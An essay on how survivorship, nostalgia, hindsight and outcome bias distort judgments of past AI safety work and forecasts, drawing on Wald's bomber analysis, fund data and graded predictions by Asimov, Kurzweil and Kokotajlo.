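# Survivorship and Nostalgia Bias in Judging Past AI Safety Work

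## How memory and selection distort judgments of past safety work

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People in the field often argue about which past techniques worked, who foresaw which dangers, and which companies kept their word. The answers influence whom others believe and fund. But much of the evidence comes from memory or from papers and web pages that still exist, and what is remembered or preserved can depend on how things turned out. So when somebody says that events have vindicated a safety technique or a forecaster, it is worth asking what is missing, which might be the same forecaster's other predictions or ten techniques from the same year that nobody mentions any more.

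Survivorship bias means drawing conclusions from the cases that remain visible when their visibility depends on how they turned out. Nostalgia bias means rating an earlier period too highly because people remember its best and least typical moments. People often confuse these biases with hindsight bias, which concerns what people expected, and outcome bias, which concerns how well they decided, but each needs a different correction.

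### Planes and funds that leave the data

The standard illustration of survivorship bias is a story about Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the story, the American military wants to armour the fuselages of its bombers because the returning planes have most of their bullet holes there. Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit in the engines did not come back. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman looked for evidence and judged most of the story to be "plausible reconstruction". Wald's eight memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), are technical and recommend nothing to the military, and only one compares different parts of the plane. Casselman softens this verdict in a postscript, noting that W. Allen Wallis,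 a colleague of Wald's, wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald reasoned the other way.

Wald mostly worked on the harder problem of estimating, from only the planes that returned, how likely a hit is to bring a plane down. Casselman gives an example with 400 planes. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The other 20 are lost, and nobody knows how many hits they took. Someone who looked only at the 60 damaged planes that returned would conclude that hits never bring a plane down.

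Assume that only enemy fire brings planes down, and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q. A plane that returned with two hits had to survive twice, which happens with probability q². Dividing each group of returning planes by its chance of returning therefore gives back all the planes that were hit, and that total is 80 out of 400, or 0.20:

0.080/q + 0.050/q² + 0.010/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

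The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of being fatal. With this value, Casselman's equations imply that about 12 of the 20 missing planes went down on the first hit, 5 on the second and 3 later.

Wald estimated how vulnerable planes were without seeing any wreckage, but he needed to know how many planes had taken off. He also needed assumptions about the lost planes, which he stated. The number of planes that took off is the denominator. In a record of safety work, the denominator is the total number of predictions, techniques or promises, including those that failed.

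(The memoranda themselves came through a filter. Wallis found a box of the group's old papers when moving house, and Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses read all of it and kept only Wald's.)

Bad investment funds tend to close, so averaging only the surviving funds overstates returns. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, collected returns for 2,071 American equity funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end, 725 had disappeared, and they had trailed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year. The overstatement in annual returns grew with the length of the sample, from 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples to 0.37 in five-year samples, 0.66 in ten-year samples and about 1 in samples longer than fifteen years.

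The bias grows with time because funds usually close only after several bad years. Many of last year's poor performers are therefore still in the sample, while most of those from a decade ago have left it. Similarly, an older period of research could look better than an equally good recent one because the older failures have had longer to disappear.

Researchers can avoid survivorship bias by counting everything that existed at the start of the period. The scorecard described in *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) does this for funds, counting those that later merged or closed as underperformers. *US Active/Passive Barometer* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026) does much the same. Of 383 actively managed funds holding a broad mix of large American companies, 8.1% survived the ten years to the end of 2025 and beat the average index fund of their type. Counting only the survivors raises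 that share to 13%. Over twenty years, the two figures are 6.4% and about 17.5%. Active managers look poor either way, so in this case the bias changes the figures a good deal without changing the conclusion.

Counting every vanished case as a failure is only a convention. Of the 725 funds that disappeared in the data of Carhart and colleagues, 36 left for unknown reasons or because the database's manager dropped them, and these had performed slightly better than their peers.

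### What people think they expected

A complete list of forecasts is of little use if nobody remembers what the forecasters said. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested for it in *I Knew It Would Happen* (published as a journal article in 1975), using President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow. Before the trips, they asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of each of fifteen possible outcomes per trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to a joint space programme. They did not tell the students that there would be a second round.

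After the trips, they asked the same students to write down their original probabilities again. Students who had forgotten them were asked for the ones they would have given before the trips. The students then said which of the events they thought had happened.

About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the two rounds were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. Based on a line the researchers fitted to the median answers, students who had given an outcome a 20% chance and later believed it had happened remembered giving it about 61%, though some of those medians rest on five or fewer judgments. The effect was weaker for events the students thought had not happened. For those, 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is hardly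 more than chance would produce.

Misremembering predictions makes the past look less surprising than it was. In Fischhoff and Beyth's study, students believed that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened. But of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, they believed very few had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth suspected that people who forget their surprises see little reason to improve their forecasting. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applied the finding to intelligence analysts, who seldom look surprised by the events they follow.

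Changing one's mind after the fact can be reasonable. Someone who draws two red balls and two blue balls from an urn of unknown mix, and then draws another blue, is right to raise their estimate of the share of blue balls above 50%. The mistake is to think that the estimate was already above 50% before the fifth draw.

*Hindsight bias*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, recommends countering the bias by writing predictions down in advance, but someone also has to reread them later. The students in the Nixon study had written theirs down and still misremembered them. People who had made no prediction showed much the same bias when they guessed what they would have said.

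### Good decisions and good luck

Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. It can occur even when everyone agrees on the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates the odds in a case about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

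That sample is tiny, and each student saw both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version, and found a wider gap. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even among the 44 who said the outcome should probably or definitely not count, the average rating was higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

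Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence, though. Baron and Hershey point out that a decision-maker may know things that the judge does not, in which case a bad result is a clue that the decision was bad. They think this matters most when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, since outsiders have little except the outcome to go on when a company keeps its test results to itself. If the company publishes those results before releasing a model, outsiders can judge the release by them, and a year without incidents should improve that judgment only slightly.

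### The best of an earlier period

Morewedge's *It Was a Most Unusual Time* (2012) traced nostalgia to a mistake about what is typical. He described the experiments in a popular article, *Was 2017 the Worst Year Ever?* (Behavioral Scientist, 2018). In 2005, Boston commuters rated the television shows of the 1980s, the 1990s or the current decade, and preferred the older decades. Some were then asked to name the best show they could remember, and others to name any show. For every decade, both groups rated the shows they named equally highly, so recalling good examples cannot by itself explain the preference. But people thought the great shows of the past were typical of their time, and the great shows of the present were exceptions.

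Someone might compare the three best safety papers of 2016 with everything that came out last month. Comparing full lists from both periods, or random samples of them, avoids this selection bias.

It is less clear whether people also forget the bad examples. A 2013 press release, *Carnegie Mellon Research Explores Nostalgic Preferences*, says that they do. Morewedge later argued that people remember the bad shows, but as better than they were, because participants rated the worst shows of the past above the worst shows of the present. That result also seems compatible with forgetting, since if people have forgotten the worst shows, the worst one they still remember will be a better show.

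In two experiments by Wildschut, Sedikides and colleagues (2026), the good feelings attached to nostalgic events faded over time and the bad ones grew. People still felt more positive about these events than about ordinary ones, and the difference was largest when the events happened. This suggests that people grow nostalgic about things that were unusually good to begin with.

### How large the distortion can get

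A short formula covers the cases where the record loses successes and failures at different rates. Suppose that a share p of all safety interventions works, that people remember a success with probability s, and that they remember a failure with probability f. The success rate among the remembered cases is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If 20 of 100 interventions work, the true success rate is p = 0.2. If people remember 90% of the successes (s = 0.9) and 20% of the failures (f = 0.2), they remember 18 successes and 16 failures, so 53% of the 34 interventions they remember worked. The table keeps the true success rate at 20% and varies the recall rates.

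| s | f | Successes remembered | Failures remembered | Apparent success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | 16 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 4 | 72 | 5% |

The remembered odds of success are the true odds multiplied by s/f, so the bias depends only on that ratio. If successes and failures are equally likely to be remembered (s = f), the apparent success rate matches the true one on average, though a small sample is still noisy.

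The ratio of 4.5 in the first row is only an illustration. Data on fund closures give a lower one. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 23% of the worst-performing quarter of American equity funds merged or closed within the next five years, compared with 10% of the best quarter. If staying open counts as staying visible, s/f is 0.90/0.77, or about 1.17, which would make a true success rate of 20% look like 23%. The ratio may well be higher for safety research, because failed work can disappear in more ways than a fund can. For example, authors can delete it, or publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, may keep it from appearing at all.

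The formula also assumes that people correctly grade whatever they remember. That assumption fails if Morewedge is right that people remember bad examples as better than they were. Suppose people remember all 100 interventions but recall a quarter of the 80 failures as successes. The apparent success rate is then 40% instead of 20%.

The last row of the table covers the opposite case, in which failures are more memorable than successes. This is a serious possibility for safety work. Baron and Hershey remark that nobody usually sets up a commission of inquiry into a decision that turned out well. Similarly, a safeguard that fails may lead to an incident and news coverage, whereas one that works prevents an accident, and people are bad at noticing things that did not happen. Fischhoff and Beyth offered a similar explanation for their weaker result on events that had not occurred. A field that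 mostly remembers its failed safeguards will underrate its safeguards overall, so it would be wrong to assume that the past always looks better than it was and to discount every old success.

### Building a fair record

Researchers can build the list instead of guessing at s and f. Three kinds of record are relevant to AI safety: records of forecasts, of techniques, and of the promises that AI companies make about safety. Forecasts are dated statements about what AI systems would do and when. Techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Building the list takes much the same work for all three.

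Scoring starts with a sampling frame, a list of everything eligible to be scored, fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes. For example, the list could be all the predictions in a document, rather than only the ones people still talk about.

The next step is to find the missing outcomes, which means looking for abandoned projects and deleted pages as well as papers. Some items are censored, meaning that their final outcome is still unknown when the record is made. A forecast about 2035 is one example. It should stay on the list as unresolved, because dropping it shrinks the denominator of the success rate, and counting it as a failure penalizes forecasters for looking far ahead.

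To guard against hindsight, graders use the original wording and criteria they set beforehand. If they are judging whether a decision was good, rather than whether it worked, they also need to know what information the decision-maker had. The resulting track record consists of the scored results for all items in the sampling frame, including failures and unresolved items.

A track record still needs a comparison. To show skill, a forecaster must beat a baseline, which is a simple method such as extending a trend. A technique should be compared with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if nobody had used it. Promises need a comparison too, because a company that promises to continue doing what it already does can keep that promise without making anything safer.

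## Choosing whose predictions to count

The choice of which forecasters to include can determine how accurate past forecasts appear, before anyone grades a prediction. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this problem in reply to people who think AI will soon transform the world. He asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and warned against looking only at those who are famous for a few big successes.

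### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to meet Cowen's demand. He was then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a stake in whether long-range forecasts deserve any trust. At his request, Arb Research, a small consultancy, graded the predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made in their nonfiction. All three thought hard about future technology, but they are famous for their fiction. Karnofsky says he picked them because he vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction" and searched online for who they were.

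That is a much better method than asking who got the future right. One reader noted that the selection could still be biased, since a writer whose imagined future soon looks ridiculous may never become a classic. Another pointed out that Asimov was also a well-known futurologist. Both are reasons to think the sample is somewhat biased toward good predictors, although Heinlein's results make a large bias hard to believe.

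Arb collected 475 files, covering about 33% of the three writers' nonfiction. These were the texts it could get in digital form, which may not be typical of the rest. Arb then searched the files for predictions, dropped those with no bearing on technology, and graded the others on two scales. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, gives the scale for correctness: 2 for "unambiguously right", 1 for "ambiguous or near miss" and 0 for "unambiguously wrong". The scale for difficulty runs from 1 to 5:

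1. already generally known
2. the consensus among experts
3. speculative, but in line with the trend
4. above the trend, or oddly detailed
5. prescient, with no trend to go on

The table shows the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The percentages leave out the middle grade.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right | Technology only | Difficulty 4 or 5 |
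| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) |

Karnofsky called Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between. Asimov and Clarke have nearly the same overall hit rate, so Karnofsky's ranking of the two depends on how surprising he found their hits. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would hover a foot or two above the road. Some of Heinlein's hits were less surprising, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel.

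The difficulty scale is meant to capture this, but the graders already knew what had happened when they applied it, which invites hindsight bias. One of Arb's researchers smirked at a claim, then realised it had come true under another name. Clarke predicted in 1964 that communications satellites would let friends reach each other anywhere on Earth. This counted as difficult when Karnofsky drafted his article, but Arb later lowered it to a 3, which Karnofsky thinks is wrong. Only 11 of Clarke's technology predictions were difficult, had a definite date and came out clearly right or wrong, so reclassifying one noticeably changes the percentage.

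Readers disputed the grades for correctness too, and Arb offered $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed as a result. Heinlein had predicted that a giant radar net, run by an electronic brain, would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb marked this right, apparently because of autopilots. When a reader objected, Arb changed the grade to ambiguous, though the reader still thought the prediction was simply wrong. The same reader thought Arb was too harsh on Heinlein's 1949 claim that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb kept its grade. It had taken the claim to mean mass space travel, because the passage leads up to it with an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon. After a query about Asimov's prediction of permanent space cities, Arb reclassified it as unresolved, since the text gave no date earlier than the year 3000. One change made the record look worse and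 the other made it look better, so they don't suggest that Arb was flattering its subjects.

Graders can also disagree about how many predictions a text contains. Spicer, of Sage, had OpenAI's o1 model repeat Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov, in which Arb had found 14 predictions. In the run Spicer reports, the model found 15. Ten of them matched Arb's, and 7 of those got the same score. In other runs it found between 12 and 17. Spicer suspects the model merged some statements about space that Arb's readers had counted separately. A newer model would probably be more consistent, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as one prediction.

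### A list of futurists

The blogger Dan Luu, also writing in 2022, took his names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He gave far lower scores: 7% for the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business writer Patrick Dixon. Only these three of the fourteen names got a usable percentage. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague, too few or too far in the future to grade, and Luu left six out.

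Depending on the conclusion they wanted, someone could cite Luu to show that futurists are hopeless or Karnofsky to show that they do reasonably well. Part of the difference probably comes from who is on each list. People get onto a list of futurists by making bold predictions for a living, and bold predictions usually fail. Asimov and Clarke, who are on Karnofsky's list, didn't depend on bold predictions for their living, so they were freer to say that progress in some field would be dull.

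Luu also wanted to know what good forecasters do differently. Nobody on the Wikipedia list had a good record, so he chose from memory some people who had decent ones, which he admits could introduce several biases. He chose the programmer Steve Yegge (about 50% accurate), the economist Bryan Caplan (23 bets won out of 23) and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, whom he did not score. He concluded that accurate forecasters know their subject in depth, whereas the futurists mostly applied one or two big ideas to everything.

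This conclusion may well be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Luu remembered these people because they had been right, so the sample gives little information about how many equally knowledgeable people were wrong. Luu himself gives the example of Steve Ballmer, who as head of Microsoft had information as good as his predecessors' and still said that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant market share. Luu has a better case for including Yegge, who kept making accurate predictions after Luu first noticed him, because those later predictions cannot have influenced the choice.

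Another problem is that forecasters can also select what they bet on. Caplan, who has a perfect record of 23 wins, mostly waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it, in one case at odds of 1 to 100. That takes good judgment, but his record is very weak evidence about whether he could predict a large change before it became obvious.

Luu's objections to the Arb study are about grading. He would have counted near misses as wrong, whereas Karnofsky left them out of the percentages along with the ambiguous cases. Arb's middle grade combines the two, but even if every prediction with that grade were counted as wrong, the shares would fall only to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Luu also found statements marked "unambiguously right" that he would not have graded at all, such as a string of questions about computers in sport, a claim that something "may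 well" happen, and a remark that pollution would become more apparent. He thinks Karnofsky was wrong to use such vague predictions to defend precise modern ones. It seems fair to me to say that vague predictions are easier to get right, but Luu accepts that the three novelists score well above his futurists even under stricter counting.

### Kurzweil's scores

Several people have graded Kurzweil's predictions, so his record makes it possible to separate the effect of which predictions are graded from the effect of who grades them. Kurzweil was the most generous grader, counting 102 of 108 predictions as accurate in one count and 127 of 147 in another. The second count is the source of the often repeated figure of 86%, which falls to 78% without the 12 predictions that came true a year or two late. Peter Diamandis, who repeated the 86%, had founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, and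 the university charged $15,000 for a nine-day course. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* notes that such ventures depend on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision.

Luu checked the Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Diamandis had cited, using the version from that time, and found 4 out of 59 correct. He read the predictions literally, so when Kurzweil joined two claims with "and", both had to be true. Luu marked wrong Kurzweil's prediction that neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. A commenter on another assessment gave Kurzweil credit for the same prediction, despite the part about genetic algorithms, because people in 1999 would have dismissed it.

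That other assessment was Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He asked volunteers to grade 172 predictions about 2009 from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) on a scale from 1 (true) through 3 (cannot decide) to 5 (false). Nine people graded for him directly, and a second group graded through Youtopia, a volunteering site. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019.

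| Graders | Predictions | What counts as right | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 147 of his own choosing | True, or a year or two late | 86% |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia | True as literally written | 7% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| 34 volunteers in 2020 | 105 about 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
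| The same 34 | The same 105 | True | 12% |
| The same 34 | The same 105 | Average grade rounds to "true" | 3% |

The two groups that graded the predictions about 2009 gave scores 12 percentage points apart. Both graded the same list, so the difference comes from the graders. The score for the 2019 predictions is 6 to 18 points lower, depending on which group's 2009 score it is compared with. The new volunteers may account for some of that drop, but the predictions were also harder because they looked twenty years ahead instead of ten. Karnofsky notes that 52% of the grades for 2019 were flatly "false".

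The last three rows count the same grades in different ways. Luu prefers the 3%, arguing that pooling everyone's grades is meaningless when volunteers can skip predictions. This is a reasonable complaint about the 2009 data, where by his count only two people graded more than half the list. It applies less to 2019, when 24 of the 34 volunteers graded everything, and leaving out the four who had skipped around did not change the rounded results. The 12% is therefore close to the share of predictions that a typical volunteer called true.

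Averaging is also flawed, because it pulls disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale. If three quarters of the graders call a prediction true and the rest call it false, its average grade is 2, or "weakly true". Predictions that most graders call false are pulled towards the middle in the same way. By Luu's method, only 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) come out as false. So the 3% is low partly because the graders disagreed.

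The score also depends on how graders split the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Splitting helped Kurzweil here, but it can also hurt him. If three claims depend on a fourth and the fourth fails, a grader who splits them records four misses where Kurzweil might record one.

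The list of predictions, the grader and the rules all changed at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference between 86% and 7%. An independent panel could settle part of the question by grading the 147 predictions behind Kurzweil's own figure.

### Who bothers to predict

Jessica Taylor publishes a yearly collection of AI predictions, with verdicts on earlier ones. *2025 in AI predictions* includes verdicts on 12 predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partially correct, and the other ten were false, mostly false or likely false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. For example, one person gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated language models.

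Taylor warns of a selection effect that can make it seem as if people who follow AI expect too much too soon. People who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely than others to expect AI to be impressive soon. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 commentators expect a dramatic advance this year and the other 900 don't. If 30% of the first group and 2% of the second post a prediction, there will be 30 bold predictions and 18 cautious ones. If the year ends without the advance, 63% of the posted predictions will have been wrong, even though 90% of the commentators were right.

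These predictions are visible because of the beliefs behind them, regardless of how they turned out, so this bias is not survivorship bias. Keeping every post would not remove it. The remedy is to ask a fixed group of people for their predictions, including those who had not planned to say anything.

The collection is also what Taylor calls a "convenience sample", and it favors specific claims about the near future. Six of the 12 predictions date from 2023 and 2024. The other six date from 2025, and Taylor listed them under the year of their verdicts with the verdicts already attached, so knowing the outcomes could have influenced which ones she included. The 16 predictions she filed under 2026 are better evidence in this respect, because she published them before anyone could grade them.

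Verdicts on these predictions also leave room for judgment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this "False in the relevant sense" because she does not accept the number of lines as a relevant measure. A grader who did accept it would have had to look up what share of lines AI was writing.

A commenter proposed a more systematic version, in which a program would gather every testable prediction that the hundred or so most prominent AI commentators made over two years and have a language model grade them. That would stop anyone from picking out individual posts. But a current ranking of commentators would favour people who became prominent by being right, so the program should use a ranking from the start of the period.

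### Fixing the sampling frame

A good sampling frame starts with a rule that gives the same names no matter who applies it, such as everyone who answered a particular survey or spoke at a particular conference. The list should be the one that existed at the time, because lists change. Wikipedia editors later removed the article about one of the futurists on Luu's list because they decided he wasn't notable enough.

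It is reasonable to choose case studies by fame. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's, to demonstrate ways of analysing predictions. These cases are enough for that purpose, but we can't tell from them how often AI forecasters are right.

The rule for choosing texts matters as much as the rule for choosing people. The simplest choice is a single document, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario "What 2026 Looks Like", because its author fixed the list of claims when publishing it. For a larger body of work, a random sample is better than the first half of a book, which is roughly what Luu read of Kaku's. Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong graded ten randomly chosen predictions by Kurzweil and found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible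 to classify. His nine volunteers later got similar results for all 172, though with only ten predictions Armstrong was also lucky.

The graders then need to decide how to split compound claims, how late a prediction may come true, and how to treat vague predictions. Vague predictions should stay in the record, marked as ungradable, as should forecasters who made only vague ones. Otherwise, forecasters could most easily avoid a bad record by being vague. If possible, two groups should grade the same items independently, as happened with the predictions about 2009.

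A prediction's difficulty is best judged by what other people expected at the time. One commenter on Armstrong's assessment had read Kurzweil's book in high school and pencilled in the margins which predictions seemed right. Notes like these would be a fairer guide to how surprising the predictions were than a grader's impression decades later.

Publishing the list of predictions in advance removes most of the doubt about selection. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the coming year and later marks each as a hit or a miss. Its misses stay published, including a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off in 2025. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. The report still chooses which predictions to make, so a high hit rate could just mean that it chose easy ones.

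A frame may have been chosen after the fact if the total changes from one telling to the next without explanation, or if every forecaster on the list has a famous success. A record with no ambiguous items is also suspicious, since Armstrong's volunteers could not classify slightly more than 10% of Kurzweil's predictions as true or false.

It also matters who nominates the forecasters. In response to *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a question to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter admitted being tempted to name Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, only because they disagreed with him and expected his record to look bad. They said they would never cite such a cherry-picked comparison to a policymaker. Marcus made the only fully correct prediction about 2025 in Taylor's collection.

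## Grading a written scenario, prediction by prediction

*What 2026 looks like* (2021) is probably the best-known AI forecast written as a history of the future. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, wrote an account of 2022, then an account of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued this way to 2026. The story contains dates, dollar amounts and quantities of computing power, so readers can compare it with what happened. But it contains no probabilities, so they can't use the usual measures of forecasting accuracy, such as the Brier score. They have to turn the story into a list of claims and mark each one, and the result depends a lot on how they do that.

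Such a story is unlikely to come true as a whole, and Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge from his quickly. If a scenario makes 35 claims and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, 28 will be right on average, but the chance that all 35 are right is only about 1 in 2,500.

### Turning a story into claims

One sentence in the chapter on 2023 describes the largest AI models. They are bigger than the previous year's and have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training them takes a whole year, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and uses a significant fraction of the chips Nvidia makes. A grader could count the description as five predictions or as one, and that choice can raise or lower the score, as it can with Kurzweil's predictions.

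How a grader splits the scenario into claims also affects how much each idea counts. Kokotajlo devoted much of the chapters on 2024 and 2026 to AI-driven propaganda and censorship. If that idea is wrong, splitting it into ten claims instead of three produces ten misses instead of three. Because he built each year on the one before, his claims tend to be right or wrong together, so 35 of them are weaker evidence than 35 independent forecasts.

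Some claims are easy to overlook. Kokotajlo mentions the lead-up to "Harris' election" when describing how political campaigns use AI in 2024. Donald Trump won that election, so strictly speaking this is a wrong prediction, though it has little to do with AI and Kokotajlo may not have meant it as a prediction.

The grader then needs criteria for judging each claim. Kokotajlo's first claim about 2022 is that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, is "finally obsolete". When a reader questioned this around the end of 2022, he replied that there was pretty much no reason left to use the original GPT-3, but admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were. The claim is right if it means that there was little reason left to use the original GPT-3, and a near miss if it means that public models would be as good as he expected.

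Dates can also make a prediction hard to grade. In the chapter on 2024, China and the United States are in a "full-on chip battle" with export controls and tariffs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists this as an error because the American restrictions began in late 2022. But the sentence accurately describes 2024, so it is wrong only if the grader reads it as a prediction of when the battle would start.

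The way partial hits are counted can change a score more than one might expect. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts for past years. Its score is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if each partial hit counts as half, and 59% if one leaves out partial hits altogether, as Karnofsky did with the science fiction writers.

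### A scorecard made in an hour

In February 2025 a reader graded the chapters on 2022, 2023 and 2024. The grader listed every statement that could reasonably count as a meaningful prediction, even ones as loose as "The hype is building", and scored them for correctness (0 to 2) and difficulty (1 to 5) on Arb Research's scales. The table shows the published counts, with totals across the years added.

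| | Total | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of the rows | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |
| Published totals | 35 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

The published totals for the last two grades are each one too low. The three published totals add up to 33, which is also the number of predictions the grader states in the text, but the total printed next to them is 35.

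The grader reported a mean score of 1.43, which matches neither the yearly rows nor the published totals. With 2 points for a right prediction and 1 for a partly right one, the rows give (2 × 19 + 9) / 35 = 1.34 and the totals give (2 × 19 + 8) / 33 = 1.39. A mean of 1.43 over 35 predictions would require 50 points, but the rows add up to 47. The grader changed several marks after showing a first version to someone else, so the table and the mean may come from different versions of the spreadsheet.

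The grader's conclusion that over half the predictions were completely right still holds, since the share is 54% on one count and 58% on the other. But a difference of a few percentage points on a hand-made scorecard means very little, and graders should publish their marks for every item, as this one did, so that others can redo the sums. How partial hits are counted matters more than the slip. In the yearly rows, the score is 54% if partial hits count as wrong, 67% if they count as half, 73% if they are left out and 80% if they count as right.

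The share of completely right predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. Nearly half of the predictions come from the 2024 chapter, so a grader who divided that chapter into fewer predictions would have reported a better overall score.

Marking the whole list took about an hour, or less than two minutes per prediction. The grader relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick web search. Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, saw the first version but did not review every prediction carefully or endorse all the marks.

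The grader had so little time for each item that some verdicts were bound to be debatable. The grader thought one of the worst predictions was that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 as chatbots ran out of new users, but a reader found it "completely on the money". The grader thought one of the most impressive was that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, Clara Collier counts that prediction as a miss because companies did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agrees.

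A third verdict may be right even though its evidence was wrong. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. To support this prediction, the grader cited a model that used 3.5 × 10²⁴, about 14 times less. A reader suggested citing xAI's Grok-2 instead, which used 3 × 10²⁵.

To account for difficulty, the grader multiplied each prediction's correctness mark by its difficulty mark. On the resulting scale of 0 to 10, Kokotajlo averaged 3.37, compared with 2.50 for Isaac Asimov in Arb's study. Kokotajlo's average for correctness alone was also higher, at a reported 1.43 against Asimov's 0.82. The grader called the comparison "somewhat unfair", which understates the problem, because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most about three.

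Multiplying also has odd effects. A near miss on a prescient claim earns 5 points, while a clear hit on something experts already agreed about earns 4. A wrong prediction earns nothing, whether it was daring or foolish. As in Arb's study, hindsight may also have affected the marks for difficulty. Kokotajlo later recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him the scenario seemed about right, so some of the claims that now look prescient would have seemed ordinary to them.

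### A language model as grader

The grader also tried using OpenAI's o3-mini to find the predictions. The model listed predictions from the text in short pieces, then went through the text again with that list as input to look for more. It found 29, of which the grader accepted 23. The grader had missed two of those 23, including one in a sentence that contained the word "predict".

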